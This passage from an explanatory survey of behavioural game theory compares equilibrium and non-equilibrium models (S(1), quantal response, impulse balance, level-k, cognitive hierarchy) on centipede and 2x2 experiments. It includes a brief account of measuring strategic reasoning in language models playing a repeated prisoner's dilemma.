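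| Player 2, observed | 1 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 31 | 14 | 8 |
| Player 2, S(1) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 35 | 34 | 17 | 10 |

S(1) scores 0.77 with nothing fitted to the data. No model that predicts one fixed set of frequencies for all first movers and another for all second movers could score better than 0.76. The setting suits S(1), since subjects chose whole plans and saw mainly what those plans earned.

However, the match is to the average, and individuals differed a lot. Most choices of "never" by second movers came from two people who settled on it for the rest of their session. Predicting each subject's choices from her own frequencies over the 100 rounds scores 0.54 but requires six parameters per person. A reinforcement model, in which plans that have earned more become more likely, scores 0.56 with two parameters, because it adjusts to each person's habits as she plays.

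### Contests in simultaneous games

The best-known comparison of these concepts used simultaneous-move games. *Stationary concepts for experimental 2x2-games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) covers twelve games with two options per player, in which the only Nash equilibrium requires both players to randomize. The data come from 108 independent groups, each of which played for 200 rounds. The paper compares Nash equilibrium, quantal response, payoff sampling, action sampling (exact best replies to a sample of the opponent's choices) and impulse balance. Under impulse balance, a player who would have earned more with her other option feels an impulse towards it. The impulse grows with the amount she missed, and losses count double. In equilibrium, her impulses in the two directions are equal.

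In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games* (2011), Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree corrected errors in the calculations and found that Nash equilibrium still fitted clearly worst, but the other four concepts did about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games*, accepted the corrections but disputed that the four were about equal. In their new test, both sampling concepts did significantly better than quantal response over all games, and impulse balance did at least as well as quantal response. Brunner and colleagues also found in other experiments that the competing concepts overtook impulse balance once they too included loss aversion. Selten and colleagues replied that this result depended on a single game, and that in their own data loss aversion made Nash equilibrium and both sampling concepts fit worse.

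The best-fitting parameters varied widely across the datasets that Brunner and colleagues examined. The best λ ranged from 0 to 3.62, the best sample size for action sampling from 1 to 12, and the best sample size for payoff sampling from 1 to 6. Selten and colleagues concluded that a model whose parameters change with every dataset describes data after the fact more than it predicts them.

The best-fitting λ differs even more between two experiments on shared resources, though mostly because of their payoff units. In Elinor Ostrom and colleagues' experiment, each member of a group of eight divided ten tokens between a private market and a common pool. In Juan Camilo Cárdenas's experiment, each member of a group of five chose how much to extract, and the maximum was always best for the individual. Logit quantal response fits Ostrom's data best at λ = 18.2 and the choices of Cárdenas's students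 best at λ = 0.09, a ratio of more than 200. With a single λ for both, logit quantal response has a total squared error of 0.078, compared with 0.022 for the stable S(1)-equilibrium.

However, λ is measured per unit of payoff. The logit frequencies for Ostrom's game use payoffs in dollars, and a player there earns about 66 cents per round in equilibrium, while a player in Cárdenas's game earns 320 points. Counting Ostrom's payoffs in cents changes her λ to 0.18, only twice Cárdenas's. A single λ of 0.09 for each cent or point then gives a total error of about 0.013, lower than that of payoff sampling. Equating a cent with a point is also arbitrary, so this doesn't show that quantal response fits better, but the ratio of 200 between the original λs is very weak evidence about the subjects' rationality. Neither concept fits the villagers whom Cárdenas also tested, who chose the lowest extraction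 more than twice as often as students did. The best λ for them is zero, which means random choice, but restraint is a more plausible explanation among people who manage a common resource every day.

Results from two-by-two games with mixed play apply only partly to game trees. They show that people respond gradually to payoff differences, and that small samples can account for some departures from Nash equilibrium. But every option keeps occurring in these games, so they cannot test what players believe at points they don't expect to reach, or whether players carry out threats. Each player also has only one decision point, so the games cannot distinguish trying whole plans from trying single moves. They also do not test ABEE or cursed equilibrium.

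### Rivals that drop equilibrium

In all the concepts so far, players respond in some way to what the others really do. Level-k models drop this condition. A level-0 player chooses at random, and every other player thinks that the others reason one step less than she does. A level-1 player therefore replies optimally to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on.

In the four-move centipede, level-k reasoning produces backward induction one step at a time as the level rises. A level-1 player 1 expects player 2 to take or pass with equal probability at each move. He values passing at move 3 at 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 6.40 = 3.60, so he always passes. A level-1 player 2 passes at move 2 and takes at move 4. A level-2 player 1 expects this and takes at move 3, so a level-3 player 2 takes at move 2, and a level-4 player 1 therefore takes at move 1.

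The level-k model runs into a difficulty in sequential games, because a player may see a move that her opponent's supposed level would never make. In *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (2023), she then assigns her opponent the highest level below her own that fits what she has seen. In Po-Hsuan Lin and Thomas Palfrey's dynamic cognitive hierarchy model, a level-k player instead starts with beliefs about all the lower levels, in their true proportions, and updates them by Bayes' rule as the game goes on. The levels in this model follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ. *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* suggests that the hierarchy model suits situations where people may already have learned those proportions, and that its own model suits unfamiliar ones.

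For the 1992 four-move game, τ = 1.3 is close to the best-fitting value. Level-0 players toss a coin at each move. Every higher-level player 2 passes at move 2 and takes at move 4. A level-1 player 1 always passes, and higher levels take at move 3. The predicted rates of taking at the four moves are 0.14, 0.14, 0.51 and 0.92. The hierarchy is closer than AQRE to the observed rate of 0.07 at move 1, but its prediction for move 2 is well below the observed 0.38. Its misfit is about 451, compared with 425 for AQRE and 527 for random choice.

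Hu and colleagues use the hierarchy to predict that people pass for longer when they choose among reduced plans. They discuss an earlier experiment by García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík that compared this method with move-by-move play in four centipede games. Move-by-move play ended earlier in the three games where the hierarchy predicts a difference, and there was no effect in the fourth. Hu and colleagues also fitted three models to the choices of their 192 subjects: the hierarchy, AQRE, and a hybrid in which players in the hierarchy make logit errors. The table gives the negative log-likelihood, so lower is better. The random column follows from the number of options.

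| How subjects chose | Random | Hierarchy (τ) | AQRE (λ) | Hybrid (τ and λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move by move | 1,497 | 1,009 | 975 | 920 |
| Full plans | 2,396 | 1,939 | 1,789 | 1,786 |
| Reduced plans | 1,597 | 1,311 | 1,194 | 1,166 |

AQRE fits better than the hierarchy under all three methods, so allowing for errors matters more here than allowing for wrong beliefs. Combining the two models improves the fit significantly, except when subjects specified full plans. In move-by-move play, the fitted λ of AQRE is 0.013 per point, or about 0.65 per dollar, close to the 0.61 for McKelvey and Palfrey's six-move game. The similarity may be partly luck, because the newer experiment paid subjects for only one game in six under each method and a dollar bought more in 1992.

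The quantal hierarchy model in Evans and Prokopenko (2021), *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, relaxes both assumptions in another way. A player has a precision β, which works like λ, and treats a choice k steps ahead as made with precision βγᵏ, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so later choices look noisier to her. With γ = 1 the model reduces to logit AQRE, and if β also grows without bound it reduces to backward induction.

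Evans and Prokopenko's model fits the 1992 centipede data well. Its precision falls along the tree, as did the separate estimates of λ for the four-move game between the first move and the last. Rising stakes could also explain that decline, as they do under Luce's rule. The model's parameters are larger in the six-move game than in the four-move game, which Evans and Prokopenko interpret as greater use of processing resources. AQRE's λ is smaller in the six-move game, which suggests less rational play.

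Its bargaining results are less convincing. In a two-stage game from Ken Binmore and colleagues, player 1 demands a share of 100, and player 2 accepts or makes a counteroffer over a smaller total. Across eight rates of shrinkage, backward induction predicts demands from 10 to 80, while average demands ranged from 50 to 62. The model predicts averages between 57 and 65, but it uses a new β and γ for every rate. Guessing 57 each time comes closer to the observed averages than the model does, although the model also describes how individual demands spread around them.

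*Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) tests which models best explain individual subjects' play. It uses sixteen centipede games in which the candidate models make different predictions. Depending on the game, the total payoff grows, shrinks, stays constant or varies. Subjects chose plans and received no feedback until the end. In most games, only about 10 percent took at the first move. The paper then estimates the share of the population that fits each model: exact equilibrium, altruism, quantal response, level-k, and McKelvey and Palfrey's model of selfish players who may face an altruist.

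Level-k and quantal response explained most of the choices that departed from equilibrium, each for different subjects, and altruism contributed almost nothing. This conflicts with the 1992 data, where adding a few percent of altruists improved AQRE's fit. One possible reason is that so few altruists barely affect a population estimate but can change what everyone else expects. Part of the improvement in 1992 may also have come from assuming that everyone in a mixed population made errors at the same rate.

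### What a good fit can show

A model with more parameters fits better almost automatically, so a good test is to estimate the parameters on one set of games and predict play in another. The mixture of types in Iriberri and colleagues passed such a test, predicting choices in centipede games that were not used to estimate it.

Hu and colleagues used a pilot to choose their games. They estimated τ = 1.25 for the hierarchy from 16 people in the pilot and got the same value from the main data. The model still failed to predict which games would show the larger effects of reduced plans, so a stable parameter doesn't guarantee correct predictions. The hybrid, fitted to the same pilot, correctly identified those games, but they made that calculation after the main experiment.

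A fitted λ can also mislead about how a player decides. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, had seven language models play a fifteen-round prisoner's dilemma without knowing when it would end. Backward induction therefore had no last round to start from, and cooperation could be an equilibrium. Excluding empty replies, the models cooperated 89 to 95 percent of the time throughout. Yet for six of them the best-fitting λ was zero, which means choosing either action with equal probability. The payoff measure used in the estimate gives limited weight to later rounds, so it usually assigns defection the higher payoff. Because a logit player with positive λ never chooses the lower-payoff action more than half the time, a positive λ could not account for such frequent cooperation.

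An earlier version of the study reported a λ of 1.10 for the seventh model, but most of that model's replies were empty and the software had recorded them as defections. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew the estimate. They treat λ as a summary that depends on the model and the payoffs, not as a measure of rationality, and note that it also reflects the randomness setting used to generate the models' text.

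If errors shrink with practice, players should move closer to sequential equilibrium. Subjects in the constant-sum games did so. The evidence from games with growing piles is mixed. McKelvey and Palfrey saw some convergence in 1992, but Nagel and Tang found no clear trend when they examined the same sessions one by one. In Nagel and Tang's own experiment, players did not move towards taking at once over 100 rounds, and λ did not rise when estimated separately for each block of ten rounds. Fictitious play, in which each player replies optimally to the past frequencies of the other side's choices, predicts that players will gradually reach equilibrium. It scored 1.32, worse than random choice.

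Subjects adjusted in both directions. When a first mover had planned to take at move 7 and did so before the opponent, he chose a later move in the next round 35 percent of the time and an earlier one 5 percent. When he had planned to take at move 9 but the opponent took first, he chose an earlier move 38 percent of the time and a later one 13 percent. Players who took first did not learn how long the opponent would have waited, so they tried waiting longer. This offset the shifts towards earlier taking and kept most choices in the middle of the game.
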